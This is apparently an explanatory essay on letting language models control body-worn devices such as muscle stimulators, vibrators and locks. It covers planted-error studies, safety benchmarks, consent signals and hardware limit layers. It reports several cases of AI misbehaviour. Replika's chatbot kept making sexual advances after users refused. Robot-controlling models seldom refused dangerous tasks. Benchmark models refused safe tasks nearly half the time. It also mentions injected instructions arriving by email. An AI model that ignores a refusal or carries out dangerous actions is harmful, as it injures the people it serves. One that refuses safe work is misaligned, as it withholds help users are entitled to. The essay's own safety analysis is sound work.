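In the golf task, the user's right hand was already on the club and the left hand had to join it. Without information about the user's pose, the system treated both hands as already in place and produced no instructions, even though it had a photograph. This mistake was harmless, but it would be more serious if a system treated an electrode as still on the forearm after the wearer had moved it.

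The full system was more accurate but slower. It took an average of 23.6 seconds to produce its instructions, compared with 7.2 seconds for the plain model, because it calls the model three times instead of once. Someone standing in front of a closed window can wait that long, but a wearer who asks for a softer setting probably can't. Even a newer model that took a quarter as long would leave the wearer waiting about six seconds. Requests to stop or reduce the intensity are simple enough for ordinary software to handle, so they needn't wait for the model.

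### When the instructions were deliberately wrong

Ho and colleagues then recruited 12 people to try six tasks each, for a total of 72 trials. Everyone received correct instructions for the window, and everyone opened it. In each of the other tasks, the first set of instructions contained a planted error:

- For the pill bottle, the system turned the cap without pushing it down first.
- For a magnetic tool that picks up nails, it pulled the release handle before picking up any.
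- For a disposable camera, it added meaningless elbow movements.
- For an avocado tool, it turned the neck instead of the hand.
- For a can of spray paint, it shook the left hand while the can was in the right.

Participants succeeded in 92% of all trials and in 90% of the 60 trials with a planted error. The reported percentages suggest that they worked around the error themselves in about 15 of those 60 trials and recovered in another 39 by telling the system to "think again". They failed in the other six.

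This is encouraging, but "think again" worked better in the study than it would in real life. The researchers had prepared correct instructions for each task, and the system always gave them on the second attempt. A live model might repeat its mistake or make a new one. The 39 recoveries are good evidence that people can recognise a bad instruction, but they provide little evidence that asking the model again will produce a good one.

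Other conditions made the task easier than ordinary use. The researchers computed all the instructions in advance, so nobody had to wait 23.6 seconds for them. A human operator listened to the participants and pressed the correct keys, which avoided speech-recognition errors. Participants started in fixed poses, and an experimenter had calibrated the current. All the participants were right-handed, and their average age was about 25.

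The researchers turned off the spoken announcements to observe how people reacted to the stimulation alone, so the study didn't test whether confirmation helps people catch errors before they happen. It also wasn't designed to test how quickly someone could stop a painful movement.

Participants also often had to interpret the movement and repeat it with more force, because the stimulation was too weak to open the pill bottle. This gave them a chance to leave out anything that seemed wrong. A vibrator's motor carries out the command directly, so the wearer can't correct it first.

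The paper won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2026, a major conference on human-computer interaction, but in a University of Chicago article Lopes described the equipment as "a superhero suit" for the lab, not something to wear every day. He also said that AI models would need to sense what the user feels as well as see what they see. For devices on the body, sensing what the user feels may matter more than better reasoning.

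### FlightAxis

*Hand by Hand* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes FlightAxis, a system that uses muscle stimulation to teach people to fly a simulated aircraft. It is built with GPT-4o, which receives simulator data and relevant passages from flight manuals. If the aircraft drifts, the system stimulates the trainee's forearm to move the control stick in the opposite direction, and a voice names the instrument to look at. The trainee can still move the stick against the stimulation.

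As in Chicago, people set the current. The researchers adjusted its intensity for each trainee and asked five volunteers to compare four patterns of stimulation. To prepare trainees for a manoeuvre, they chose a pattern that rises and falls, and to correct a mistake, they chose one that only rises.

The researchers first tested the model's judgement on 6,747 one-second records of simulated flight. It had to complete every step, use the right format and give an instruction that suited the state of the aircraft. Its average accuracy over four manoeuvres was 93.2%. At that rate, a system that made one judgement a second would be wrong about four times a minute. The model was also less accurate in abnormal conditions, when a trainee most needs good advice (92.8%, compared with 95.6% in normal conditions).

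Next, 36 people who had never flown practised steep turns, half with FlightAxis and half alone. Both groups then took a test without FlightAxis. The abstract says that FlightAxis significantly reduced the time people took to complete the task, but in the results section the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). Times fell by an average of 26.4 seconds in the FlightAxis group and 15.6 seconds in the other.

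The groups differed significantly on only one measure of flying performance, the share of time people kept to the right altitude, and it is unclear which group did better. Xiang and colleagues report a change of 0.21 for the people who practised alone and −0.02 for the FlightAxis group, and treat this as a success for FlightAxis. If a positive number means improvement, the people who practised alone did better. If it means decline, they got much worse while the FlightAxis group barely changed. Either way, the FlightAxis group didn't improve much, so the study doesn't show that the stimulation taught them to hold altitude.

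Participants in the study wanted more accurate control of direction to avoid overcorrection, and the researchers acknowledge a delay of several seconds, which may have contributed to the problem. If the aircraft drifts right and the trainee moves the stick left, an instruction to move left that arrives three seconds later will push the stick too far. The instruction was correct for the data the model received, but the trainee had already responded to the drift.

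### Judging physical danger

A model can carry out a request accurately and still hurt someone, because an ordinary instruction can be dangerous in some settings. *GuardianBench* (2026) focuses on this problem and argues that tests of harmful text and low-level controls on a robot's movements don't measure whether a model can recognise such cases.

The newest results are from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on 1,632 robot tasks using images from AI-generated video. Each task shows a single image or a sequence. The model has to decide whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or add precautions. In the sequences, it can also correct a failure itself or call for human help. An answer counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the danger and proposes a suitable action.

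Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of sequences fully correct. When a task required an intervention, it went ahead without one less than 5% of the time. Much more often it was too cautious, failing to simply proceed in 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks and 42.1% of the safe sequences. In an assistant that controls a vibrator, that much caution would be irritating and might lead wearers to switch to one with fewer safeguards.

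Models also made mistakes after correctly identifying a danger. In sequences where the right response was to continue with precautions, GPT-6 Astra chose that response and identified the risk, but still proposed an inadequate action in 27.1% of those cases. Similarly, an assistant controlling a vibrator might recognise that the wearer's skin is sore, promise to be careful, and then set a moderate intensity with no time limit.

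When Cui and colleagues removed the earlier images from the sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 43.1%. Shuffling those images lowered it almost as much. These results support giving a model an accurate, ordered record of what a device has done, since a motor's current speed doesn't show how long it has been running.

Tests on a real robot were less reassuring about recent models. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of a two-armed robot and asked them to do four dangerous tasks, 20 times each. Four models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But when asked to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in water, no model refused any of these tasks more than once in 20 attempts.

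Both studies tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models rarely overlooked the need for a precaution in *EmbodiSafety*, but almost never refused those three requests when they controlled the robot. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. One plausible explanation is that *EmbodiSafety* lists refusal and precautions among the possible answers, which reminds the model to consider safety. When controlling the robot, the models also had a tool for giving up, but their main instruction was to do the task. If this explanation is right, a model could pass a written test about muscle stimulation and still neglect precautions when a wearer asks it to start the current.

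Leet and colleagues also used ordinary software to reduce any command that exceeded the robot's operating limits. Such limits are useful, and the paper cites earlier tests in which unsafe actions by a GPT-6 Astra system damaged the hardware and eventually halted the evaluation. But a robot arm can put a screwdriver in a toaster without exceeding its limits. Similarly, a muscle stimulator's maximum current depends on what its electronics can deliver, and may be far more than a particular wearer can safely take.

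None of these benchmarks involves a device on someone's body. In some ways they are probably easier than the real problem, because a camera can show a toaster or an exposed blade but not a pacemaker, a blood clot or a muscle that has begun to break down.

### Would the wearer notice?

The Chicago participants noticed most of the planted errors. Whether someone using a vibrator would do as well depends on how they noticed them.

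Seven of the 12 participants at some point judged an instruction by its result, for example when a bottle cap stayed on. The purpose of a vibrator command is the sensation itself, so there is no separate result to show that an intensity of 0.3 should have been 0.2.

However, eight participants at some point rejected an instruction because the movement was unexpected or illogical, without waiting to see whether it worked. Wearers should likewise notice large, sudden errors immediately, such as an intensity of 0.9 when they asked for something gentle. But they can notice the error only after feeling it, so this does little to protect against a painful muscle contraction or the first stroke of a thrusting machine.

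Smaller errors are harder to recognise. If the vibrator starts at 0.3, the wearer can't easily tell whether the model made a mistake or whether this is what "gentle" means on that device. In five of the six failures in Chicago, the system shook the wrong hand, and the participants did not report understanding that the can needed shaking. They still painted successfully, so they had little reason to suspect that they had missed something. A session can likewise feel fine while skin is starting to chafe, and the man who damaged his muscles in an EMS suit felt no pain.

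People may also mistake an error for something intended. Four participants in Chicago did this, one of whom decided that meaningless elbow movements were meant to bring the camera's viewfinder to their eye. A wearer has more reason to make this mistake when the assistant is supposed to improvise, because an unexpected change of speed might be part of the experience. One man whose Cellmate lock was hijacked first thought his partner was playing a game.

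A missing duration may be the hardest error to notice, because nothing changes when the motor should have stopped. The participants in Chicago were awake, concentrating on a task and describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher, whereas someone using a vibrator may be distracted, drunk or asleep.

Researchers could study wrong commands with a small motor attached to participants' forearms instead of a sexual device. Participants would agree beforehand that some commands would be wrong, then ask for settings in their own words. The system would sometimes run the motor slightly too hard or for too long. The most useful measurements would be the smallest error participants report, how long they take to report an error, and how often they assume it was intentional.

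## Consent and the signals a machine takes for it

A system can keep a vibrator running at the intensity the wearer asked for ten minutes earlier, even though the wearer no longer consents.

Consent hardly comes up when someone controls their own vibrator, because they choose what they feel. It matters when someone else controls the device, such as a partner in another city, or when a language model picks the intensity from the conversation. The wearer then feels touches they didn't choose, so the system needs evidence that they agree. A consent signal is anything a system takes as evidence that a person agrees to what is happening, or no longer does.

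### The conditions for consent

Writers on consent usually set four conditions. For the invented vibrator, they might work like this:

- Free: the wearer can refuse without losing something they need. A companion app that turned cold whenever its user declined would put this in doubt.
- Informed: the wearer knows roughly what the device will do, and who or what will be choosing.
- Specific: agreeing to gentle vibration for ten minutes isn't agreeing to an hour of it, or to a different device.
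- Revocable: the wearer can change their mind at any moment, and the device then stops.

*Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a paper about voice assistants, matches these conditions to similar ones in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and lets people withdraw it at any time. The paper also lists a fifth condition, that consenting should be unburdensome. This is hard to meet when a device changes speed every few seconds. If the assistant asked permission for each change, the wearer might soon say yes just to end the questions, and those answers would be poor evidence of what they wanted.

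Feminist writers developed a stricter standard, affirmative consent, to prevent sexual assault. In *Yes*, Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021) define it as requiring a person to ask for, and earn, enthusiastic approval before interacting with someone else. They use it to analyse social media. Strengers and colleagues (2021) apply a similar model, "FRIES", to technology that involves the body, including human-like devices and games played with the body. It requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific.

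Enthusiasm is a poor general requirement for consent to a device's actions, though it is sensible to look for it in a sexual partner. Someone can agree out of mild curiosity to let a muscle stimulator move their fingers, and that agreement seems valid.

The more useful idea for an engineer is that consent has to continue. *How sexual consent can help us design better technology* (Nickels, 2021) summarises an argument by Jathan Sadowski and Yolande Strengers, who criticise technology companies for asking a single yes-or-no question at sign-up. They recommend learning from people who practise BDSM (sex involving restraint, power or pain), who have long treated consent as an open dialogue. Strengers and colleagues turn such practices into a guideline with five parts: "traffic light" words for carrying on, slowing down and stopping; ongoing dialogue; care afterwards; safewords; and limits stated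 in advance.

Some feminist philosophers reject the idea of consent as permission and describe it instead as partners feeling along with each other from moment to moment. On that view, a language model probably can't take part in consent, even with a better sensor. They may be right about what good sex between people involves. But permission is the idea that a designer can act on, because a device can stop when someone withdraws permission, whether or not it can feel anything.

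### What can pass for consent

Software keeps several records that are easy to confuse with consent, including account authorisation. A wearer's settings may let a partner raise the intensity to 0.6 in the evening, but they don't show that the wearer wants it at 8:40 on a particular evening, during a phone call.

Acceptance of terms of service is even weaker evidence of consent. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) quotes Reddit's terms, under which using the site counts as agreeing to the terms and consenting to its data collection. If a toy's app used the same wording, opening the app to check the battery could count as agreeing to whatever the model did.

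A stored preference, such as a record that the wearer liked an intensity of 0.4 last Friday, at least comes from the wearer. People who arrange sex online seem to treat such information as a plan. In *Computer-Mediated Consent to Sex* (2021), a study of the dating app Tinder, some participants agreed to specific acts by message and then confirmed them aloud when they met. The assistant could do the same by offering 0.4 and waiting for an answer. It can apply a remembered limit without asking, however. If the wearer once said never to go above 0.5, the worst result of obeying that limit after it is outdated is a session that is too gentle.

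A wearer may comply without consenting. One who asks twice for something softer, gets no change and gives up is putting up with the device. Coding Rights, a digital rights group, objects to reducing consent to a lack of active resistance, and argues that technology companies have extended this low standard to personal data. A developer could easily make the same mistake, because a program that checks only for objections will find none once the wearer has stopped objecting.

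### Explicit words

A clear "yes, a bit stronger" is the best evidence of consent a conversation can provide. If the wearer is awake, reasonably sober and the one typing, it shows that they want this change now, but not that they will still want it in five minutes. The system doesn't need to check these conditions before accepting a clear "no", but the "no" protects the wearer only if the system acts on it.

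Users of Replika, a companion chatbot with more than 10 million registered users, have complained that it sexually harassed them. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of the app from the US Google Play Store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They discarded very short and long reviews and kept 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 identified 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. The researchers rejected 240 as false positives and analysed the other 800.

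In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described sexual behaviour by the chatbot that persisted despite their discomfort, in some cases after they had said "no" several times. In 85, they described safety measures that failed. Some had voted down the chatbot's messages or told it to stop. Others had chosen a relationship setting such as "friend" or "brother", and the chatbot made advances anyway. In another 93 reviews, users complained that the chatbot started a romantic or sexual exchange and then prompted them to buy a subscription to continue. If those users were right that the advances were meant to sell subscriptions, the company stood to profit from behaviour that users were refusing.

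Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. Children can't consent to a sexual interaction, however clearly they say yes, so such a product has to exclude them before it can treat any signal as consent.

The study can't show how common the problem was. People with a complaint are more likely to write a review, and the researchers couldn't see the conversations or the reviewers' ages and genders. They left out longer reviews to save money, although those may have been the most informative. They also didn't check the roughly 34,000 reviews that GPT-3.5 had rejected, though the model had agreed well with human readers on a sample of 500. Harassment complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews. Namvarpour and colleagues date that peak to December 2023, after their data end, but their timeline points to December 2022.

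Replika's replies in those years came from GPT-2, GPT-3 and the company's own version of GPT-2, all primitive by today's standards, so the reviews are weak evidence that a current model would ignore a "no". They are better evidence of the effects of a company's decisions. Complaints rose around the time Replika introduced erotic selfies, and fell sharply after an Italian regulator intervened and the company restricted sexual features. The company's choice of features probably mattered at least as much as the model's understanding of refusal.

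### Hints and hesitation

People often refuse without saying "no". According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), they soften refusals with apologies, hedges, explanations and alternatives. A wearer might write, "This is nice, but I've got an early start." This message could be a request to stop or just a remark about tomorrow.

Language models refuse very differently from people. In that paper's tests, 90% of the models' refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% on average began with an explanation. A model may still understand people's hints, just as a person can understand a dialect without speaking it, so a developer can't judge how well a model recognises polite refusals by looking at how it refuses.

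*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) gave models requests in which a victim had refused implicitly, softly, explicitly or defensively, and counted how often the models failed to decline. The victim's relationship to the other person affected the results more than the history of consent did. ChatGPT 5.2 failed to decline 10% to 11% of the time whether the victim had never consented, had consented only in a particular situation, or had explicitly withdrawn consent. It failed to decline 4% of the time when the history wasn't explicit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to decline 1.8% of requests where the victim had consented in a particular situation, and a higher share where the victim had never consented.

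Those patterns are strange if the models were weighing consent, since one would expect the most caution where a person had never agreed or had withdrawn consent. But a model can decline because the subject looks dangerous, without working out whether anyone has refused, so the results don't directly measure whether models recognize refusals. A developer of the invented assistant would need a more direct test, such as mixing hesitant refusals with similar remarks that aren't refusals, then counting how often the assistant carries on when it should stop and how often it stops for no reason.

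### Silence, sleep and drink

If the wearer sends nothing for ten minutes, the chat looks the same whether they are enjoying themselves, asleep, frightened, or in the shower with the vibrator left running on the bed.

Sleep is the clearest case in which silence can't count as agreement, because a sleeping wearer can't withdraw it. It is harder to decide whether a wearer can agree beforehand, for example by telling the assistant to keep going after they fall asleep. Such a request may be free, informed and specific, and the only thing missing is the ability to revoke it while asleep.

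People can consent to something they won't be able to stop. Patients agree to operations under general anaesthetic and can't change their minds halfway through, yet hardly anyone thinks surgeons operate on them without consent. But an operation may require the patient to be unconscious, its benefits are usually large, and trained staff watch the patient throughout. A vibrator doesn't require its wearer to be unconscious, the wearer loses little if it stops, and nobody is watching for the casing to warm up or the skin to chafe. The assistant should therefore check periodically that the wearer is responsive and end the session if they don't respond, even if they had asked it to continue.

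Alcohol is more difficult because intoxication comes in degrees. Someone who has had a glass of wine can still consent, but someone too drunk to understand what they are agreeing to can't. A chat model has little evidence for judging the cases in between. Misspelled messages, for example, might come from a drunk wearer or from a sober one typing with one hand.

The assistant can handle drunkenness sensibly without diagnosing it. It can accept "stop" and "softer" from anyone in any state. It can keep increases within limits the wearer set before the session, and refrain from suggesting anything stronger. These restrictions apply only to what the model may do on the wearer's behalf when their agreement is in doubt. Some people will call this paternalistic, since an adult is free to get drunk and use a vibrator, but the wearer can still do so with the buttons. For muscle stimulation, where alcohol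 is a reason not to use the device at all, the assistant should refuse to start if it has reason to think the wearer has been drinking.

### "No" in character

During role-play, a wearer's words may not express what they want. A wearer playing a captive may say "no, please stop" as part of the scene and be annoyed if the vibrator stops, but may say the same words ten minutes later because they do want it to stop.

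A safeword is a word that has no place in the story, such as "red", which everyone agrees beforehand will end the scene, whatever else is going on. "Yellow" can mean slow down, for a wearer who wants a change without ending everything. Because the meaning is fixed in advance, ordinary software can look for the word and nobody has to interpret tone, though a microphone may still fail to pick it up.

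An unused safeword is much weaker evidence than a used one, so the assistant can't assume the wearer is fine just because they haven't said "red". The wearer may have forgotten the safeword, may be too distressed to speak, or may have concluded that the system ignores what they say, as some Replika users did.

Before anyone has agreed on a safeword, the model should treat "no" as a refusal. If it drifts into a dramatic story without being asked, it can't treat the wearer's objections as dialogue. The role-play exception should begin only when the wearer has asked for it outside the story, chosen a safeword and shown that it works by using it once. The exception should end with the scene, so that a "no" the next morning has its ordinary meaning.

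During an agreed scene, a user may object in a way that doesn't fit their character. If a user playing a captive says "my leg's cramping" or uses their partner's real name, the assistant should pause the device and ask, in plain language, whether they want to go on. The question may spoil the mood, but a human partner in the same scene would probably ask it too.

### Sensor readings

Because words are ambiguous, a designer might prefer to measure the body. A toy with a pressure or temperature sensor could estimate how aroused the wearer is, and the model could treat rising arousal as permission to continue. This assumes both that the body's response shows how aroused a person feels and that feeling aroused shows that they consent.

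The best-known evidence on whether genital response matches felt arousal is a meta-analysis by Chivers and colleagues (covered by Medical Xpress, 2010). It combined 132 laboratory studies from 1969 to 2007, with 2,505 women and 1,918 men. Researchers typically showed volunteers sexual films, measured changes in the penis or in blood flow in the vagina, and asked the volunteers how aroused they felt. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

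A rough calculation shows how little help this is to a designer. Assume that both measures follow a joint bell curve, and pick someone whose genital response is above the median. The chance that their reported arousal is also above the median is:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

This gives about 73% for men and 58% for women, compared with 50% by chance. The men's figure may also be too high for a device that reads its sensors live. When men rated their arousal during the film instead of after it, their agreement dropped to the women's range.

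Some later results are less discouraging. *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men* found correlations between genital and subjective arousal of 0.57 in men and 0.43 in women. The choice of sensor also matters. One common measure of vaginal blood volume appears to rise with anxiety as well as sexual interest, so a toy that relied on it might speed up because the wearer was afraid. All these volunteers were responding to films, stories, pictures or fantasies in a laboratory, whereas a vibrator stimulates the same part of the body that the sensor measures.

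Better sensors might make the first assumption true, but the second would still be false, because a person can be aroused and want to stop if they are tired or have just remembered that a guest is coming. *Victim Sexual Arousal During Nonconsensual Sex* (2024) reviewed reports on 136 male and 250 female survivors and confirmed that both men and women can respond physically during sex they haven't agreed to. The review couldn't estimate how often this happens because the studies used such different methods. Brotto Lab cites a 2004 review that put it at around 4% to 5% but relied heavily on anecdotes and clinical reports. That review also concluded that arousal, and even orgasm, doesn't show that a person consented.

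Sensor readings are more useful as a reason to stop than as a sign of consent. The Chicago muscle stimulator ends a movement when the wearer pushes against it, without having to infer what the wearer feels. Similarly, a vibrator could turn itself off when it detects that it is no longer against the body. A designer could also have the system ask the user a question when their heart races, without ever letting heart rate override a "no".

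### Whose consent do RealDoll's lessons concern?

RealDoll plans to make consent a selling point. Fullerton reports that some of its next robots will be able to give their owners spoken lessons about sexual consent. The article's summary makes the stronger claim that the robots won't have sex until the owner has learned about consent.

Such lessons could concern other people's consent, with the robot as a sort of tutor. They could also concern the robot's own simulated consent, which the owner has to earn by finishing the lesson. Dazed's *One of the world's most famous sex robots can now revoke her consent* describes a precedent in Samantha, an earlier robot whose maker added a "dummy mode" that it enters when its partner is too aggressive. Whether a robot's refusal matters morally depends on whether the robot can be wronged, so *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* argues from moral status. Someone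 who thinks it can't be wronged might still like the feature, hoping it will help owners practise better habits.

The system shouldn't treat a completed lesson as the owner's consent to anything. A person can finish a lesson, understand all of it, and still want a connected toy to stop five minutes later.

This will matter more as the products do more. The new robots are essentially dolls with heads that talk and move, so they can do little to an unwilling owner. But the handheld toys are meant to share the robot's memory, so something the owner told the app's avatar on Monday might influence a toy on Friday, as a stored preference with all the usual weaknesses. The heads have no cameras yet, though the company is developing them, so for now the robot's main evidence of what the owner wants would be what they say.

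### Deception about who is in control

So far the wearer has at least known who was choosing. Sparrow and Karas (2020), in *Teledildonics and rape by deception*, consider cases where the wearer is deceived about this. They imagine future devices that transmit the movements of sex between two people over the internet. In one case, a woman believes she is connected to her husband, who is overseas, but a hacker has taken his place. Sparrow and Karas argue that this is rape by deception if using these devices counts as sex. The woman may never find out or suffer, but the hacker has still profoundly wronged her.

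Sparrow and Karas argue that knowingly taking a risk isn't the same as consenting to the thing risked. A woman who stays the night at a friend's house, aware that he might assault her, hasn't agreed to be assaulted. This is their reply to the objection that, because nobody can be certain who is at the other end of an internet connection, anyone who uses such a device agrees to whoever it turns out to be. They concede that connecting a device might come to mean accepting anyone if people one day stopped caring who was at the other end, but people plainly do care at present.

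It is less clear that using the device counts as sex. If it is only masturbation at a distance, a charge of rape is much harder to sustain. Sparrow and Karas give the example of a man who calls a sex line and uses a toy on himself, believing that the woman on the phone is 20 and aroused, when she is 50 and doing a crossword. Few people would call that rape, even though he wouldn't have used the toy if he had known. Sparrow's *Masturbation, Deception, and Rape* is about this puzzle.

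The wearer of the hypothetical vibrator agreed to let only their partner control it, so control by an impostor fails the "specific" and "informed" conditions for consent, however gentle the impostor is. A designer doesn't have to decide what the law would call this wrong.

In the case most relevant to language models, which involves no impostor, Sparrow and Karas imagine a husband who secretly replaces his own live movements with a recording of someone else's. Their reasoning seems to imply that this is also rape by deception, which they admit is counterintuitive. A modern version would be a partner who gets bored, hands the controls to a chatbot and goes to do something else. Every security check passes, because the partner has logged in properly and the chatbot stays below 0.6. Some wearers wouldn't mind, but others would feel that their partner's attention was the whole point and that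 they weren't getting what they had agreed to.

A simple remedy is for the wearer's app to show whether commands come from the partner, the assistant or a recorded pattern, and to ask the wearer before the source changes. The app can't detect when a friend is holding the partner's phone or when the partner is copying a chatbot's suggestions by hand.

The person holding the remote can also be deceived. In another of Sparrow and Karas's cases, a hacker swaps the connections of two couples, and all four people reasonably believe that the person at the other end has agreed. An assistant that handles the wearer's messages could cause a milder version by accident. If the partner writes "more?" and the assistant answers "yes" for a wearer who has fallen asleep, the wearer's own software has given the partner a false signal of consent. An assistant should never answer that kind of question for the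 wearer.

### How much evidence a model needs to continue

Developers who want Claude or another model to run a device from the conversation may feel that the conversation already supplies the evidence. Their argument might go like this:

1. The wearer agreed when the session started.
2. The model has received everything they have said since.
3. If they had stopped agreeing, they would have said so.
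4. If they had said so, the model would have understood.
5. Therefore, the wearer still agrees and the model may continue.

The first premise is often true, but only for what the wearer agreed to. Consent to something gentle doesn't cover whatever the model improvises half an hour later. The second is roughly true of typed messages but less true of speech, since a groan or a sharp breath may not be transcribed.

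The third premise is the weakest. It fails for anyone who is asleep, very drunk or too frightened to speak, and for anyone who has tried objecting and found it useless. The fourth probably holds when someone bluntly says "stop" to a current model, but it has not been shown to hold for hints.

Silence is some evidence that a wearer still agrees, because most people would say something if they wanted a vibrator to stop. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely they are to speak up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance in any ten minutes that a wearer stops agreeing. If 80% of such wearers would object in a way the model recognizes, then after ten quiet minutes the chance that this wearer no longer agrees is only 0.2%. If just 10% would object, the chance is 0.9%, so the silence is almost no evidence that the wearer still agrees.

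The usual reply is that a system should need less evidence to stop than to start. This can sound like a double standard, but both rules follow from a single comparison. Let H be the harm of running the device on someone who doesn't agree, and C the cost of a needless pause. If p is the probability that the wearer doesn't agree, running the device is worthwhile only when:

p < C ÷ (C + H)

If acting without the user's agreement is 99 times as bad as pausing needlessly, the system has to estimate at least a 99% probability that the user agrees before it starts, and it has to stop if that estimate falls below 99%.

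The same calculation shows why earlier consent can't be relied on indefinitely. If wearers who don't object straight away never do, the chance that a silent wearer no longer consents grows with time. With the invented numbers, it passes 1% after 50 minutes for wearers who usually speak up and after 20 minutes for those who rarely do. Each check-in restarts the count. Nobody has measured the real figures for devices like these, but any plausible ones would give some time limit.

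The reply holds only if a needless pause does little harm. That is true of a vibrator, which the wearer can restart in seconds, but not of every device, since "stopping" a lock could mean leaving it shut. An assistant that stopped at every sigh would also be useless, and its owner might well replace it with one that never stopped. Frequent pauses would be especially bad for people who enjoy role-play, because convincing acting would interrupt the scene.

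Better signals, such as a safeword and "yellow", are the way to reduce those drawbacks. When the assistant is unsure, it can lower the intensity first and then ask, which barely inconveniences a willing wearer. Once it has stopped because of doubt about consent, the old yes no longer counts, and it should not start again until the wearer gives a new one.

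## Limits and stops that do not depend on the model

A wearer should be able to stop a vibrator without relying on a language model to understand them. The model may be offline, slow or mistaken, or it may be following instructions from a stranger's email. A designer can guard against all of these with a limit layer, which is ordinary software or hardware that can block or reduce any command the model sends.

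*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, argues that when mistakes have irreversible physical effects, bounding the model's errors matters more than improving its average behaviour. An assistant that chooses a good intensity 999 times out of 1,000 can still hurt the wearer with the remaining command. With a strict enough limit on intensity, even a much worse assistant would mostly annoy the wearer rather than injure them.

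### Safe states

A device's safe state is the condition it should enter when something fails. For a vibrator, that state is off, because the wearer loses very little and can restart it in seconds.

A lock on the body should fail open. A motor-driven lock usually stays in whatever position it was in when the power is cut, so it needs a spring or a mechanical release that works with a flat battery, which the Cellmate didn't have. But a lock that opened whenever the phone lost its signal would be useless to buyers, who want to feel locked in. One compromise is a release behind a seal that the wearer has to break. The wearer can then always get out, and their partner can see afterwards that they did.

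The safe state is less obvious for devices that squeeze. In Buttplug, a level of 0 means full release, but according to *OutputCmd and OutputType*, devices differ in whether they hold a level until the next command. A device that holds its level might stay tight after the power fails, so it needs a valve that opens when power is lost. Turning off a muscle stimulator is nearly always right, although the wearer may drop a hot pan if the stimulator was keeping their fingers closed around it.

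An insulin pump has no simple safe state after a fault. If it stops, the patient goes without insulin they need. If it continues at a rate that was high because the patient had just eaten, they may get too much. Its designers have to choose a modest dose that is tolerable for a while and include an alarm to alert someone who can take over.

### Pauses, stops and emergency stops

A pause turns off the motor but keeps the session, so "carry on" is enough to resume. An ordinary stop ends the session, and restarting requires everything the first start did. An emergency stop is for when something is going wrong, and it must work whatever the rest of the system is doing. A watchdog is a timer that stops the device when expected messages stop arriving, even if nobody does anything.

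Factories have had emergency stops for a long time, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) sets out how they should behave. The standard excludes hand-held machines, so it probably doesn't apply to most sex toys, but its main rules are still useful:

- One human action triggers the stop, and it is available at all times.
- It overrides every other function, but doesn't interfere with other protection, such as the release of trapped people.
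- It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and resetting it doesn't restart the machine.
- The person pressing the button doesn't have to think about what else will happen.

If a delayed command arrives after the wearer has pressed an ordinary stop, it may restart the motor. An emergency stop stays in force, so it blocks the command.

The rule about trapped people matters for locks because a button that cuts all power would trap the wearer if the lock needs a motor to open. A lock's emergency function should therefore open it, and the wearer should be able to use that function without first working out whether the lock has power.

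ISO also distinguishes between cutting the power immediately (category 0) and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power (category 1). A vibrator can use category 0. For a thrusting machine, stopping at full depth might be worse than withdrawing first. The standard permits an emergency stop to reverse a movement, but doesn't cover how to design the reversal.

ISO doesn't accept even a good stop button as a substitute for other safeguards. Someone has to press it, and a wearer who is asleep or whose hands are tied can't.

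### Capping a command

Caps protect the wearer without anyone having to react. A limit layer for the invented vibrator could set the intensity with this rule:

u = min(r, M, p + R × t)

Here u is the intensity the motor gets, r is the intensity the assistant requested, and M is the maximum the wearer has allowed. The last term limits how quickly the intensity can rise. In it, p is the intensity when the request arrived, R is the largest permitted increase per second, and t is the number of seconds since the request arrived. A request for a lower intensity takes effect immediately, because r is then the smallest of the three numbers.

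A similar rule sets the duration:

d = min(s, S, T − e)

The assistant requests s seconds. S is the time limit for a single command, T is the limit for the whole session, and e is how long the motor has already run.

Suppose the vibrator is at 0.2 and the wearer asks for a bit more. The assistant mistakenly sends `set_intensity(level=0.9, seconds=600)`. The wearer's maximum is 0.6, the intensity can rise by 0.1 a second, one command can last two minutes, and the motor has already run for 29 minutes of a 30-minute session. After one second the intensity is:

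min(0.9, 0.6, 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.3

After four seconds it reaches 0.6 and stays there. The duration is:

min(600, 120, 1,800 − 1,740) = 60 seconds

The motor therefore runs for another minute instead of another ten.

The result is still wrong, because a wearer who asked for a bit more probably wanted about 0.3 and got 0.6. But the intensity passed 0.3 after one second and took another three seconds to reach 0.6, which gave the wearer time to object. A cap on the rate of change turns a sudden jolt into a rise that the wearer can interrupt, and for muscle stimulation this may be more useful than the cap on intensity.

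The limit layer should refuse impossible values rather than cap them, and leave the motor at its current setting. If the assistant sends 3 on a scale that ends at 1, something has gone badly wrong, and capping the value at 0.6 would still run the motor on a meaningless command.

### Where the limits go

Intiface's *Feature Configuration* describes a settings panel where users can scale each actuator on a connected device. This limit is outside the model and applies to any program that sends commands through Intiface. But in the invented example, the partner's commands arrive through a different app, so they would bypass it. The firmware is the best place for limits that should apply to everyone because it is the only software that receives every command, but usually only the manufacturer can add them there.

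Firmware is also the best place to make commands expire. A vibration command in Buttplug carries a speed but no duration. According to design notes in Buttplug's *Spec Changelog* (2026), such a value stays in force until another command replaces it or a stop arrives. Only the connector therefore tracks the assistant's 30 seconds. It has to send a stop when the time is up, and the motor keeps running if that stop is lost.

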